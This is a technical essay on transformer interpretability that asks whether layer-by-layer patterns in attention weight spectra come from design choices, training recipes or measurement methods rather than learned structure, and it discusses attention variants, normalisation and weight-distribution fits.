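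Li then removed the antisymmetric part of each head's QK matrix, which distinguishes token $i$ attending to $j$ from $j$ attending to $i$. For one induction head, this raised the loss on a copying task from 0.21 to 1.77, but for most heads it made little difference. None of the spectral measures predicted which heads depended on that part, even though one correlated with a head's role.

Across seven models, the spectra of the heads that attend most strongly to the previous token also differed with how the model encodes position. The typical such head ranked between the 79th and 89th percentiles of its model for rotation in the three models with rotary embeddings, and between the 14th and 26th in the four models with other position schemes. Heads with the same function can therefore fall at opposite ends of a spectral classification because of a design choice.

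## What separates an artefact from emergent structure

The heads in Li's study did the same job with very different spectra, apparently because their models encode position differently. By contrast, *Spectral Taxonomy of QK Circuits in Transformer Models* claims that design choices cannot explain patterns across depth. Judging that claim first requires defining what it means for a design choice to explain a pattern.

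### What would remove the pattern

The definitions below classify a pattern by what would have to change for it to disappear. Philosophers such as David Lewis and James Woodward analysed causes in roughly this way. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) draws on both for its account of mechanistic explanation, which has to identify causes as well as correlations.

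| Kind of pattern | What would remove or move it | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Architectural artefact | another design choice, such as a different norm placement | data, recipe, statistic |
| Recipe artefact | another initialisation, optimiser, learning rate or weight decay | design, data, statistic |
| Measurement artefact | another way of computing, pooling or storing the statistic | the model itself |
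| Emergent structure | different training data, or no training; changes to design, recipe and statistic leave it in place | – |

Measurement artefacts are the easiest to find, because the analyst only has to redo a calculation. Xu (2026), in *Gradient-Direction Sensitivity Reveals Linear-Centroid Coupling Hidden by Optimizer Trajectories*, trained a two-layer transformer on four arithmetic tasks at once and looked for the directions in weight space that affect its features. Directions computed from the optimiser's updates affected the features no more than random directions did. Directions computed from each task's own gradient, at the same checkpoints, had 20 to 45 times the effect of random ones. The updates had blended four competing tasks, so the apparent lack of structure was an artefact of the method.

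The definitions should cover only changes to realistic alternatives that would leave the model working about as well. If they covered every change, every depth profile would be an architectural artefact, since a model with one layer cannot have a pattern across layers. Nobody can try all the realistic alternatives, so a claim of emergent structure is always provisional, but it gets stronger as the pattern survives more changes.

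An architectural artefact may also need training before it appears. Because a sliding window adds no weights, the global and sliding-window layers of a freshly initialised model normally have the same distribution of weights. Any difference between their spectra arises during training, but it is still an architectural artefact if it would disappear when every layer had the same attention span. Comparing a model with a randomly initialised copy, as Min and Wang did, can therefore show that a pattern needs training, but it can't rule out the design as a cause.

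### Cause and function

What caused a pattern and whether it matters to behaviour are separate questions. Patterns that come from design choices sometimes matter to behaviour and sometimes don't, and the same is true of learned patterns. The two questions are easy to confuse because "artefact" sounds like "unimportant".

| | Matters to behaviour | Makes little difference, or does harm |
|---|---|---|
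| **Design or recipe caused it** | retrieval in global-attention layers | much of the movement of attention weights under a standard optimiser |
| **Learned from data** | induction heads | highly selective neurons in image classifiers |

Induction heads are the easy case, since disabling Wang's community of heads removed most of the model's copying. (A measurement artefact has no function, because it isn't in the model.)

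Global layers are harder to classify. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, disabled attention in three hybrid models, whose other layers carry information in a recurrent state. The models' accuracy at finding a planted sentence in a long text fell to zero. The attention layers' longer reach does not fully explain this result. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, trained matched models that alternate full attention with a more efficient kind. Limiting the full-attention layers to about 2,048 tokens sharply raised the models' error on long texts, while limiting the efficient layers made little difference, even when those layers were recurrent and could in principle carry information from any distance.

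The design seems to have made retrieval easier to learn in the full-attention layers, where it then developed during training. Qiao and colleagues also found that heads for long-range retrieval formed later when the neighbouring layers had a window of 2,048 tokens than when they had smaller ones. They attribute this to the wide window already supplying most of what the model needs to predict the next token. The grouping of layers by attention type is thus an architectural artefact that also reflects a real difference in learned function.

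Xu gives an example of a pattern that comes from the training recipe but does little. In models trained on a single arithmetic task, restricting each update of the attention weights to three directions made the models generalise about 2.3 times sooner, even when the directions were random. Most of the movement that the optimiser, AdamW, normally produces in those weights was evidently unnecessary for generalising, but a statistic computed from the finished weights would still include it.

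Naomi Saphra studies how models change during training. In a Quanta Magazine interview, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra describes selective neurons in image classifiers, which respond strongly to a single class, such as cats. These neurons look essential, yet the classifiers perform better when researchers stop them from forming. In an earlier essay for The Gradient, *Interpretability Creationism*, Saphra compares features like these to the human tailbone, because they may have been useful early in training but have no use by the end.

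### From a depth profile to a shared function

The reasoning behind weight-based taxonomies usually has four steps:

1. The depth profile is not random.
2. No listed design choice explains it.
3. So it reflects learned representations.
4. So the layers in a group share a function.

Darveshi states the third step as likely and treats the fourth as something to look for.

The profile across layers is usually not random, but this does little to show whether it is an artefact or emergent structure. Darveshi's test rejects the hypothesis that each layer's value is independent of its neighbours. It would also reject that hypothesis for a smooth trend, even one that developers had created by giving deeper layers smaller initial weights.

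A better comparison is to run the whole analysis on a model that can't contain the claimed structure. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. It reports a similar result for a randomly initialised BERT, where a simple classifier trained on the model's activations could predict the sentiment of film reviews with some accuracy. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for extracting features. They found that in many settings, features from random models scored about as well for interpretability as features from trained ones.

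Weight statistics are arguably less exposed to this problem, because random matrices have a known spectrum and Min and Wang's clusters vanished in a model with random weights. This is a fair defence of the first step, but it doesn't help with the second.

**No listed design choice explains the structure.** The listed choices are usually those the configuration file specifies for each layer. In Llama 3 8B, all 32 layers have the same matrix shapes, attention and norm placement, so nothing in the file distinguishes layer 3 from layer 30. That doesn't rule out design as the explanation for a difference between them.

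However, identical layers work under different conditions at different depths. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a short argument for this. Suppose that each layer adds an independent random vector of length 1 to the residual stream. The squared lengths add up on average, so after $L$ layers

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_1 + \dots + h_L\rVert^2 = L,$$

and the stream has a length of about $\sqrt{L}$. To overwrite what is already there, the next layer has to add a vector of about that length, which is 2 after four layers and 8 after 64. The required output grows with depth although no setting does.

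GPT-2's weights fit this argument. Conjecture's *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals* (2023) found that the matrices that write to the residual stream (the attention output and the feed-forward output) grow through the network, while those that read from it stay flat, or start large and quickly drop. *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining* found the same growth across pretrained models and suggests that it may reflect specialisation in later layers. Unlike growth from specialisation, growth from accumulation should appear whatever the training text is, and it should weaken if a different norm placement keeps the stream at a constant size.

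Accumulation doesn't fully explain the growth either. Conjecture found much less growth in GPT-2 large and XL than in the small and medium models, even though the larger models have more layers over which the stream can build up. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* attributes the larger outputs mainly to the learned gains in the normalisation. If so, an analyst would see the growth in the matrices only after multiplying the gains into them.

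The number of layers is a single configuration setting, but it affects layers unevenly. In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) trained pre-norm models that differed only in depth and in a learning rate tuned for each. They replaced one layer at a time with its best linear approximation and counted the layer as effective if the loss rose by more than 10%. By this count, every layer in the 12-layer model was effective, but 3 of 16, 9 of 24 and 14 of 32 layers in the deeper models were ineffective. (Their summary score for the 12-layer model is lower than this count implies, at 0.75, but it also falls with depth.) They attribute the ineffective layers to the growth of the residual stream, which means that each later layer changes the stream by a smaller proportion and comes close to copying its input.

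Norm placement changes how fast the stream grows. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Peri-LN* that the stream's variance stays roughly constant with depth under post-norm, grows about linearly when normalisation surrounds each block, and grows exponentially under pre-norm. The pre-norm growth is only linear at initialisation, so an untrained model would again not show the full effect of the design.

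The first and last layers are the clearest example of position at work. The first layer receives token vectors that no other layer has changed, and the last writes straight to the prediction. *Rank-Aware Spectral Bounds on Attention Logits for Stable Low-Precision Training* (2026) lists the largest singular value of the QK weights in each layer of four models:

| Model | Average over layers | Largest | Layer with the largest |
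|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 83.1 | 483.9 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.9 | 46.8 | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 198.4 | 463.5 | 0 |
| Llama-2-70B | 584.2 | 1,786.1 | 67 |

Three models peak in the first layer, which suggests that position is a cause. But Llama-2-70B peaks late in the model, though not in the last layer. Position seems to make the first layer different without determining how that difference appears in the weights. Darveshi left layers 0 and 1 out of every profile, which removes the most obvious effect of position, but the accumulation argument applies to all the remaining layers.

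Ruling out design choices does not show that layer groups reflect learned representations, because the training recipe or the method of measurement could also produce them. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) compares ordinary training with methods that add layers during training, and finds that the grown models make more use of their later layers. A finished model's configuration file may not record how developers trained it. The paper also tests a scaled normalisation intended to limit the growth of the residual stream. This did not measurably improve the use of later layers, which is some evidence that the growth is not the whole explanation.

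The best argument for treating a recurring pattern as emergent is that a pattern found in many separately trained models is unlikely to be an accident of one recipe. This argument is stronger when the models differ more. If they all use pre-norm and AdamW, their shared design or training recipe could explain the pattern just as well. Darveshi's Qwen3 peaks don't recur even between two sizes of model in that family.

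Layers with similar spectra don't necessarily share a function. A spectrum describes how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs, not what the model does with the result. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this kind of gap between what is measured and what is claimed an "estimand/claim mismatch". A whole layer may also be the wrong unit for assigning a function. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) observes that even neurons and attention heads often fail to match meaningful roles, and a layer average combines dozens of heads.

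Weights can also differ without changing any output. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every solution for a two-layer linear network, $\hat y = W_2 W_1 x$. As with the queries and keys of a plain head, multiplying $W_1$ by an invertible matrix and undoing the change in $W_2$ leaves every output the same. They used this freedom to choose weights that arranged a network's internal representations in the shape of an elephant while the network still solved its task.

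A small case shows what this does to a weight statistic. Suppose that the task requires $W_2W_1$ to be the diagonal matrix with entries 9 and 4. Three of the many solutions are:

| $W_1$ | $W_2$ | Stable rank of $W_1$ | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| diag(9, 4) | diag(1, 1) | 1.20 | 99 |
| diag(1, 1) | diag(9, 4) | 2.00 | 99 |
| diag(3, 2) | diag(3, 2) | 1.44 | 26 |

All three networks compute the same thing, but a taxonomy based on the stable rank of $W_1$ would separate them.

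Braun and colleagues also supply the best reply to this objection. Networks whose outputs withstand small random changes to their weights have to use representations that reflect the task. Withstanding noisy inputs or generalising well doesn't have this effect. Solutions with the smallest sum of squared weights, like the third one above, are similarly constrained. Their representations are fixed up to a rotation or reflection, and the singular values of $W_1$ are fully determined. Weight decay pushes training towards small weights, so real spectra may be less arbitrary than the elephant example suggests. The exact results cover only two-layer linear networks, though simulations in nonlinear ones agree with them.

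The freedom in the table does not affect the QK matrix, because that matrix is already the product of the query and key weights. But it can still have large singular values in directions where the layer's inputs have no component, and those values do not affect any attention score.

### Two pairs of twins

A thought experiment with a 40-layer model helps separate the explanations. The model has a peak in some weight statistic at layer 18. Its developers train a second model with the same configuration file, data and recipe, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and usually the data order. They also train a third model that differs from the original in one design choice, such as the norm placement.

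| Twin with another seed | Twin with another design | What the outcome supports |
|---|---|---|
| peak near layer 18 | peak moves or vanishes | the design choice is one of the causes |
| peak near layer 18 | peak near layer 18 | a cause that all three share: data, recipe, measurement or another design choice |
| peak elsewhere or missing | no larger change than between seeds | chance in the individual run |
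| peak shifts slightly | peak moves much further | the design choice, with some variation by chance |

A peak that is stable across seeds rules out little except chance, because the twins share everything that could produce an artefact. Real models trained from different seeds often agree. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports the same large-scale structure, with local differences, in small language models trained from four seeds, and *Logic Before Language* (2026) found that the pattern of similarity between layers varied little across three seeds.

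Variation between seeds shows how large a change must be to count as an effect. If several seeds put the peak anywhere from layer 16 to layer 20, a redesigned model with a peak at layer 19 shows no effect, whereas a peak at layer 30 would be hard to dismiss. A peak that moves between seeds may still mark something functional, since each model could learn the same skill at a different depth. Saphra uses this variation to test whether structure and behaviour are linked. If they vary together across many seeds while everything else stays fixed, they probably are.

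Darveshi suggests that Gemma 2's oscillation probably comes from its alternating local and global layers, and the second pair could test this. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Gemma 2 has one local layer for each global layer, Gemma 3 has five, and even a ratio of seven to one barely affects perplexity. If Darveshi is right, a twin of Gemma 2 with the five-to-one ratio should repeat its pattern every six layers instead of every two. Its depth profile would then look very different, even though its overall predictions would be about as good.

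Changing only one design choice between two models is hard in practice. For example, a new norm placement may work best with a new learning rate. If the developers retune the learning rate, the models differ in training as well as design, but if they keep the old one, the redesigned model may be badly trained. Training the redesigned model with each learning rate would show whether the tuning matters.

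Neither pair changes the training data, so neither can provide positive evidence of emergent structure. That evidence would require another twin trained on altered text, such as documents with their words shuffled, which keeps the word frequencies but destroys the grammar. If the peak disappeared in that model but remained after changes to the design, recipe and statistic, the developers would have good reason to call it emergent.

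## Patterns caused by the attention variant

In *Spectral Taxonomy of QK Circuits in Transformer Models*, Darveshi suggests a design cause for only one pattern: Gemma 2's oscillation, which may come from its alternating local and global attention layers. The same question now arises for many other models. In *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) catalogued 59 documented model releases up to September 2026 and found growing use of designs that mix kinds of attention from layer to layer. The layers of such a model do different jobs by design, so their weights probably differ too. An analyst needs to know which differences each variant would cause.

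### How a window changes what the weights learn

A sliding window adds no weights, so it can affect them only through training. For a plain head with QK matrix $M = W_Q^\top W_K$, the gradient of the loss $L$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial M} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \le i}\delta_{ij}\,x_i x_j^\top, \qquad \delta_{ij} = a_{ij}\Big(u_{ij} - \sum_k a_{ik}u_{ik}\Big),$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the share of attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and $u_{ij}$ is the rate at which the loss changes with that share. Every pair of positions contributes one term. In a sliding-window layer, $a_{ij}$ is zero for every token outside the window, so those terms vanish and the matrix learns only from pairs of nearby tokens.

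The share of token pairs that a local layer loses depends on its window. Gemma 2's local layers have a window of 4,096 tokens and its global layers have one of 8,192, so in a text of 8,192 tokens a local layer still covers 75% of the pairs that a global layer covers. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) gives a window of 512 tokens for Gemma 3 1B, which leaves about 3% of the pairs in a text of 32,768 tokens. If missing pairs cause the oscillation, Gemma 3 should show a stronger contrast between local and global layers than Gemma 2. These counts exaggerate the difference, though, because $a_{ij}$ multiplies each term, and a global head may give distant tokens almost no attention.

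### A period of two or a period of six

A pattern that comes from the attention layout should repeat whenever the layout does, so every two layers in Gemma 2 and every six in Gemma 3. Other mixed models allow the same kind of prediction, but several change something else in the same layers:

| Model | Repeating block | Predicted period | What else differs between the two kinds of layer |
|---|---|---|---|
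| Gemma 2 | 1 local, 1 global | 2 | nothing else in the configuration |
| Gemma 3 | 5 local, 1 global | 6 | speed of the rotary position encoding |
| ZGCM-1 | 5 local, 1 global | 6 | output gate in local layers only |
| Trinity Large | 3 local, 1 global | 4 | position encoding in local layers only |

The rotary difference in Gemma 3 comes from a setting called the base frequency. Rotary encoding rotates each pair of numbers in a query or key at its own speed, and a higher base makes the slow pairs slower. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, the global layers use a base of 1 million, raised from 10,000, while the local layers keep 10,000. The slowest pairs therefore rotate almost a hundred times more slowly in a global layer. A pattern that repeats every six layers in Gemma 3 would show that the layout matters, but not whether the window or the encoding was responsible. Gemma 2 is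 a better test of the window's effect because its local and global layers use the same base.

The two predicted patterns also differ in shape. Suppose that a statistic equals 1 in global layers and 0 in local ones, and that its profile across layers is correlated with a shifted copy of itself. In Gemma 2, the correlation is −1 for a shift of one layer and +1 for a shift of two. In Gemma 3, it is −0.2 for shifts of one to five layers and +1 for a shift of six (ignoring the ends of the stack). Splitting Gemma 3's profile into sine waves puts 40% of its variance at a period of six layers, 40% at three and 20% at two. An analyst who looked only for Gemma 2's period of two would therefore find some of it in Gemma 3 as well, and might wrongly conclude that the layout makes no difference.

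If the spikes repeated every six layers but did not fall on the global layers, that would also count against the explanation. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (Gu, Sie and colleagues, 2026) lists Gemma 3's global layers as 6, 12, 18 and so on, counting the model's input as 0. Darveshi counts the first layer as 0, which makes these layers 5, 11 and 17. The smaller models offer few repetitions to check, however. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, enough for four full blocks and two leftover local layers.

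Darveshi measured Gemma 2 but not Gemma 3. The post's code is public and runs on other models after a change to one file, but testing Gemma 3 would require a different statistic. The oscillation in Gemma 2 is in the standard deviation of the raw eigenvalues, which depends on the overall size of the matrices. Gemma 3 uses QK-Norm, which makes that size irrelevant to the attention scores, so a period of six might be missing from the standard deviation even if the layers had learned very different things. Kurtosis or effective rank would be a fairer test because neither depends on overall size. ZGCM-1 would also be useful to test because its developers released intermediate checkpoints, which would show when in training a period appears.

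Some evidence from running the models suggests that Gemma 3's global layers behave differently from its local ones. Gu and colleagues pruned image tokens in T5Gemma 2, a model built from Gemma 3's weights, by ranking the tokens on the attention they receive. Pruning worked best after layer 5 and sharply worse after layer 6, the first global layer. A learned method that ranked tokens from their hidden states did better at every layer tested. The tested range included only one global layer, so the result fits the prediction but doesn't test whether the effect repeats at regular intervals. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reports a step in the attention of Gemma 3 4B that is absent from Llama 3 8B, where every layer is global. The paper notes that the two models also differ in size, training and tokenizer, so the comparison can't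 show that mixing local and global layers caused the step.

Mistral 7B allows a partial check of another of Darveshi's patterns, the decline in standard deviation with depth. The first version had a sliding window in every layer, and Mistral AI dropped the window from the second version onwards. The decline appears in all three versions, so it doesn't seem to depend on the window. However, if the developers started the later versions from the earlier weights, the decline may have carried over from the first version.

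### Layers that depend on their neighbours

In Trinity Large and some other recent models, the global layers have no position encoding. An attention score there depends only on the two tokens' residual vectors, so any information about distance must already be in those vectors. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (Dawes, Alonso and colleagues, 2026) explains how it gets there.

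Before training, a sliding-window layer roughly averages the last $w$ value vectors. Two outputs that are $d$ positions apart share $w-d$ of their $w$ terms, so their cosine similarity is about $1 - d/w$. With a window of 64, neighbouring outputs share 63 terms, and outputs 64 positions apart share none. The similarity between two outputs therefore indicates how close their positions are. A global layer can't provide this signal over long texts because it averages over everything so far, so the outputs at positions 990 and 1,000 share 99% of their terms.

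A later global head can use the signal only if its query and key weights pick it up. The expected score at distance $d$ is $\mathbb{E}[x_i^\top M x_{i-d}]$, leaving out the constant scaling. Suppose, as the simplest case, that the vectors have length 1 and that their similarity $c(d)$ spreads evenly over all $D$ directions of the residual stream. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[x_i^\top M x_{i-d}] = \frac{c(d)}{D}\,\operatorname{tr}(M),$$

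where $\operatorname{tr}(M)$, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. A positive trace favours recent tokens, and a negative one favours distant tokens. In random weights the trace averages zero. Dawes and colleagues trained models with up to 350 million parameters and found little effect of distance on the scores at the start, then a preference for recent tokens that appeared early in training in the first, middle and last global layers.

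Training must therefore change the weights of these layers in a way that may be unnecessary in layers with rotary encoding. The measurements are of hidden states and scores, so they don't show how much the weights change. A taxonomy based on singular values could miss the change altogether, because $M$ and $-M$ have the same singular values even though one favours near tokens and the other distant ones.

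Neighbouring layers also affect how much a layer has to remember. In *Short window attention enables long-term memorization*, Cabannes, Beck and colleagues (2025) trained 1.4-billion-parameter models that alternate sliding-window attention with xLSTM, a recurrent layer that carries earlier text in a fixed-size memory. Widening the window from 128 to 2,048 tokens lowered perplexity on code from 2.551 to 2.523 but made the model worse at recalling facts from long texts. They argue that when the window is wide, the recurrent layers get little training in remembering text from beyond it. Qiao and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the late appearance of retrieval heads. Choosing a window of 128 or 2,048 tokens at random for each training batch improved performance on both short and long tasks, which supports Cabannes, Beck and colleagues' explanation.

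Cabannes and colleagues report that windows should also be short when the other layers use full attention. A wider window changes how the global layers train too, even though their own settings stay the same, so comparing local and global layers inside one model doesn't isolate the window's effect. Measuring that effect requires a second model with a different window.

### Full attention among recurrent layers

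The best evidence that the attention layout can organise a model across depth comes from hidden states. In *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs*, Bandarkar, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared four models that mix full attention with recurrent layers to similar models without recurrent layers. They ran sentences in English and 13 other languages through the models and measured how similar the hidden states of a sentence and its translation were at every layer. Their measure, SoftCKA, adapts CKA to sentences with different numbers of tokens.

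In the models without recurrent layers, the similarity rose smoothly towards the middle and fell near the end. In all four hybrids, it changed abruptly around the full-attention layers, with the largest change at the first of them. These jumps appeared in hybrids with different layouts. Qwen3.5 has one full-attention layer in every four, while Granite 4.0 H Micro has four among its 40 layers, at positions 4, 14, 24 and 34.

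Two models that mix full attention with sliding windows, Tiny Aya and OLMo 3, showed no such jumps. Comparing OLMo 3 with OLMo-Hybrid is especially useful because the developers trained both from scratch on the same data recipe. Both use full attention in one layer out of four, but the other three use a sliding window in OLMo 3 and a form of Gated DeltaNet, which is recurrent, in OLMo-Hybrid. Only OLMo-Hybrid has the jumps. Since the full-attention layers have the same spacing in both models, this suggests that the recurrent layers cause the jumps. The comparison is close to the earlier thought experiment about a redesigned twin. However, the developers excluded multilingual text from the training data, so the pair is less informative about how models process other languages.

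The direction of the change is less consistent than its location. At the first full-attention layer of Qwen3.5, OLMo-Hybrid and Granite, what the attention block adds to the residual stream is unusually similar across languages. In Ring-mini-linear and Ling-2.6-flash, which use a different recurrent design, it is unusually dissimilar. Grouping layers by this measure would give the same boundary in both sets of models, even though the layers at that boundary do different things.

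These results are compatible with the oscillation Darveshi reported in Gemma 2, which also mixes full attention with sliding windows. QK matrices could alternate in size from layer to layer while the similarity between languages changed smoothly. But the absence of jumps in similarity weakens the case that a sliding window divides a model's layers into functionally different groups.

Bandarkar and colleagues also moved the full-attention layers. They converted Qwen3-4B into hybrids with full attention in 9 of 36 layers and trained each to imitate the original on 1 billion tokens of multilingual text. The usual layout puts full attention at the end of each block of four layers. The four alternatives all put full attention in the first layer, and each matched the usual layout's final loss after about 40% of the training. The alternative with full attention at the start of each block finished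 with a loss 0.045 nats per token above the original model's, compared with 0.071 for the usual layout.

These hybrids differ only in where the full-attention layers are, so comparing them could show whether a pattern in the weights moves with the layout. But the converted layers started with the original model's query, key, value and output matrices, and a billion tokens may be too few to replace the old depth profile with a new one.

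### Query heads that share a key matrix

Grouped-query attention normally applies to every layer, so it doesn't predict a repeating pattern. It can still change the weights of all the layers at once. If $m$ query heads share the key matrix $W_K$, and $G_h$ is the gradient for the QK matrix of head $h$, the key matrix receives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_K} = \sum_{h=1}^{m} W_Q^{(h)} G_h.$$

In multi-head attention, each key matrix receives gradient from only one query head. When query heads share a key matrix, their gradients are summed, and those that conflict partly cancel. This could keep a shared key matrix from becoming as specialised as a separate one, though gradients that point in similar directions would reinforce each other.

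The QK matrices of a group also aren't independent samples, because they share a key matrix. In the extreme case, every query matrix stretches all directions equally, by a factor $c$, so $W_Q W_Q^\top = c^2 I$ and the singular values of the QK matrix are $c$ times those of $W_K$. All the heads in the group then have the same spectrum up to scale, so measuring each head's spectrum amounts to measuring the same key matrix several times.

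Real groups will be somewhere between this and independence. For $n$ heads in groups of $m$, with a correlation of $\rho$ between heads in the same group, the average over a layer is only as precise as an average over

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent heads. Llama 3 8B has 32 query heads per layer in groups of four. If $\rho$ is 0.5, they are worth about 13 independent heads, and if it is 1, they are worth 8.

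Papers that pool heads rarely need this correction for their main number, but they do need it when estimating that number's uncertainty. *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* (2026) computed the QK spectrum of every head in five models, three of them with grouped-query attention, and reports medians over all heads. In those three models, the typical head needed 66 to 75 of its 128 singular components to reach a set share of the variance. The medians describe these models fairly, but a significance test that counted every head separately would overstate the evidence. The same is true of such a test on Darveshi's layer averages. A single unusual key matrix in Llama 3 8B changes four of the 32 values in a layer's average, and its effect could be mistaken for a property of the whole layer.

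### Twelve models compared by the shape of their weights

Ding (2026), in *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions*, reports a large difference between multi-head and grouped-query models. Ding ignores where the weights sit in a matrix and looks only at how their absolute values are distributed. The method fits a Weibull distribution,

$$F(x) = 1 - e^{-(x/\lambda)^k},$$

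where $F(x)$ is the share of absolute values below $x$, $\lambda$ sets the scale and $k$ sets the shape. Taking logarithms twice gives

$$\ln\!\big(-\ln(1-F)\big) = k\ln x - k\ln\lambda,$$

so $k$ is the slope of a straight line. Ding drops the smallest 10% and the largest 10% of the values in each matrix and fits the line to the middle 80%. A low $k$ means that these values are more spread out relative to their typical size. Multiplying the whole matrix by a constant moves the line sideways without changing $k$.

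The models all start from normally distributed weights. The absolute values of these weights don't follow a Weibull distribution exactly, but the fit still gives a definite slope. The 10th and 90th percentiles are enough to estimate it. For a standard deviation of 1, they are 0.126 and 1.645. The left side of the equation is −2.25 at the first point and 0.83 at the second, and $\ln x$ is −2.07 and 0.50. The slope is $3.08/2.57 \approx 1.20$. The full fit gives 1.2054, and Ding confirmed this value on untrained Pythia models.

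Ding applied this to 12 finished base models from seven families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. In the feed-forward matrices, training hardly changed the shape: the median $k$ for each model was between 1.186 and 1.204. Query and key matrices moved much further from the reference:

| Models | Attention | Median $k$ of query and key matrices |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1 7B, OLMo 2 7B | multi-head | 0.76 to 0.99 |
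| Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, Qwen3 8B | grouped-query | 1.10 to 1.16 |
| Pythia, five sizes | multi-head, queries, keys and values in one matrix | 1.05 to 1.18 |

The feed-forward weights kept nearly the same distribution even though training changed them greatly. In the five Pythia models, Ding compared 360 matrices before and after training, and in 347 of them the change was larger than the original matrix. A statistic that describes only the shape of the distribution can therefore miss almost everything that a layer has learned.

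Ding's checks also show how easily the method of fitting can change the number:

| Share of values in the fit | $k$ for normal weights | Median $k$ of feed-forward matrices |
|---|---|---|
| middle 80% | 1.205 | 1.195 |
| middle 90% | 1.191 | 1.182 |
| all | 1.151 | 1.143 |

Including more of the extremes in the fit lowers both the feed-forward value and the reference, and the gap between them stays at about 0.01. Comparing a trimmed fit with an untrimmed one would show a difference even if the two matrices were identical.

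Pooling has a similar effect. When Ding combined the attention-output and feed-forward matrices of Pythia-70M at the first training step, $k$ was 1.153, compared with about 1.205 for each matrix alone. The matrices start with different standard deviations, and a mixture of narrow and wide normal distributions is more spread out than either.

This may also affect the main result. A layer's query matrix stacks the matrices of all its heads, which may differ in scale. If the weights in every head were normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 in half the heads and 3 in the other half, the two-point calculation above would give a $k$ of about 1.02 for the stacked matrix. A low $k$ in OLMo may therefore partly reflect differences between heads, and fitting each head separately would show how much.

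The difference between the two kinds of attention is large compared with the spread among the grouped-query models. But both models in the multi-head row are OLMo models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the attention variant from that of OLMo's data, recipe and other design choices. Ding concedes this and says that a causal claim would need the same model trained from scratch with each kind of attention. Having many matrices per model doesn't solve the problem, because all the matrices of one model share its variant and its history.

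Pythia could provide another multi-head family. Ding treats Pythia's combined matrix as a mixed case because it contains the values as well as the queries and keys. The model separates the three when it runs, so an analyst could split the matrix the same way and fit each part. Llama 2 would also help because it includes both attention variants in one family, although the models differ in size. Its 7B and 13B models use multi-head attention, and its 70B model uses grouped-query attention.

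The attention variant may not explain everything. Within Pythia, where every model uses multi-head attention, the median $k$ of the combined matrix ranges from 1.05 to 1.18. It is generally lower in models with a larger product of training steps, peak learning rate and weight decay, although model size also varies. Key sharing directly affects only the key matrices, but the query matrices of the grouped-query models are just as close to the reference. Queries and keys train together, so a change in one could lead to a change in the other. Still, as Ding notes, the sharing argument doesn't predict the size or direction of the difference.

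The choice between multi-head and grouped-query attention also does not determine the depth profile. In OLMo 1, the query or key matrices have a $k$ below 1 in layers 7 to 28 of 32, although every layer uses the same attention. The lowest value among the separately stored matrices that Ding tested most closely is 0.249, in an early key matrix of OLMo 2. The Weibull curve fits that matrix poorly, so the low value suggests that the matrix is unusual but does not reliably describe the shape of its distribution.

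A model family can have its own layer pattern for reasons unrelated to attention sharing. In a wider set of 11 Qwen models, all seven with at least 3 billion parameters had unusual feed-forward matrices in their early layers, with many weights close to zero. The affected layers are 0 to 2 in Qwen2.5 7B and 1 to 6 in the 14B model. The four 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen models did not have this pattern, and neither did any of the nine models from other families. Grouped-query attention can't explain the pattern on its own, because Llama 3 and Mistral also use it.

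Ding also compares Qwen models with and without QK-Norm. Qwen3 8B, which has it, shows more compact query and key distributions in its early and middle layers than Qwen2.5 14B, which doesn't. Ding again warns that the models differ in size, data and recipe. OLMo 2, in the same study, uses the per-layer version of QK-Norm, but its query and key matrices are among the furthest from the reference, which makes QK-Norm seem even less likely to explain the difference on its own.

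## Patterns caused by normalisation, initialisation and the optimiser

All the layers in a Qwen3 model use the same kind of attention, so a mixture of attention types can't explain the peaks that Darveshi found in its depth profiles. The way the layers normalise their vectors or the training recipe might explain them. The peaks are in a statistic that depends on the overall size of the query and key matrices, and in Qwen3 that size doesn't affect what the model computes.

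### Weights whose size has no effect

If a matrix $W$ produces the vector that RMSNorm normalises, multiplying $W$ by a positive number $c$ changes nothing after the norm:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(cWx) = \gamma \odot \frac{cWx}{\text{rms}(cWx)} = \gamma \odot \frac{Wx}{\text{rms}(Wx)},$$

apart from a tiny constant that software adds to avoid dividing by zero. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, use the standard term *scale-invariant* for such weights.

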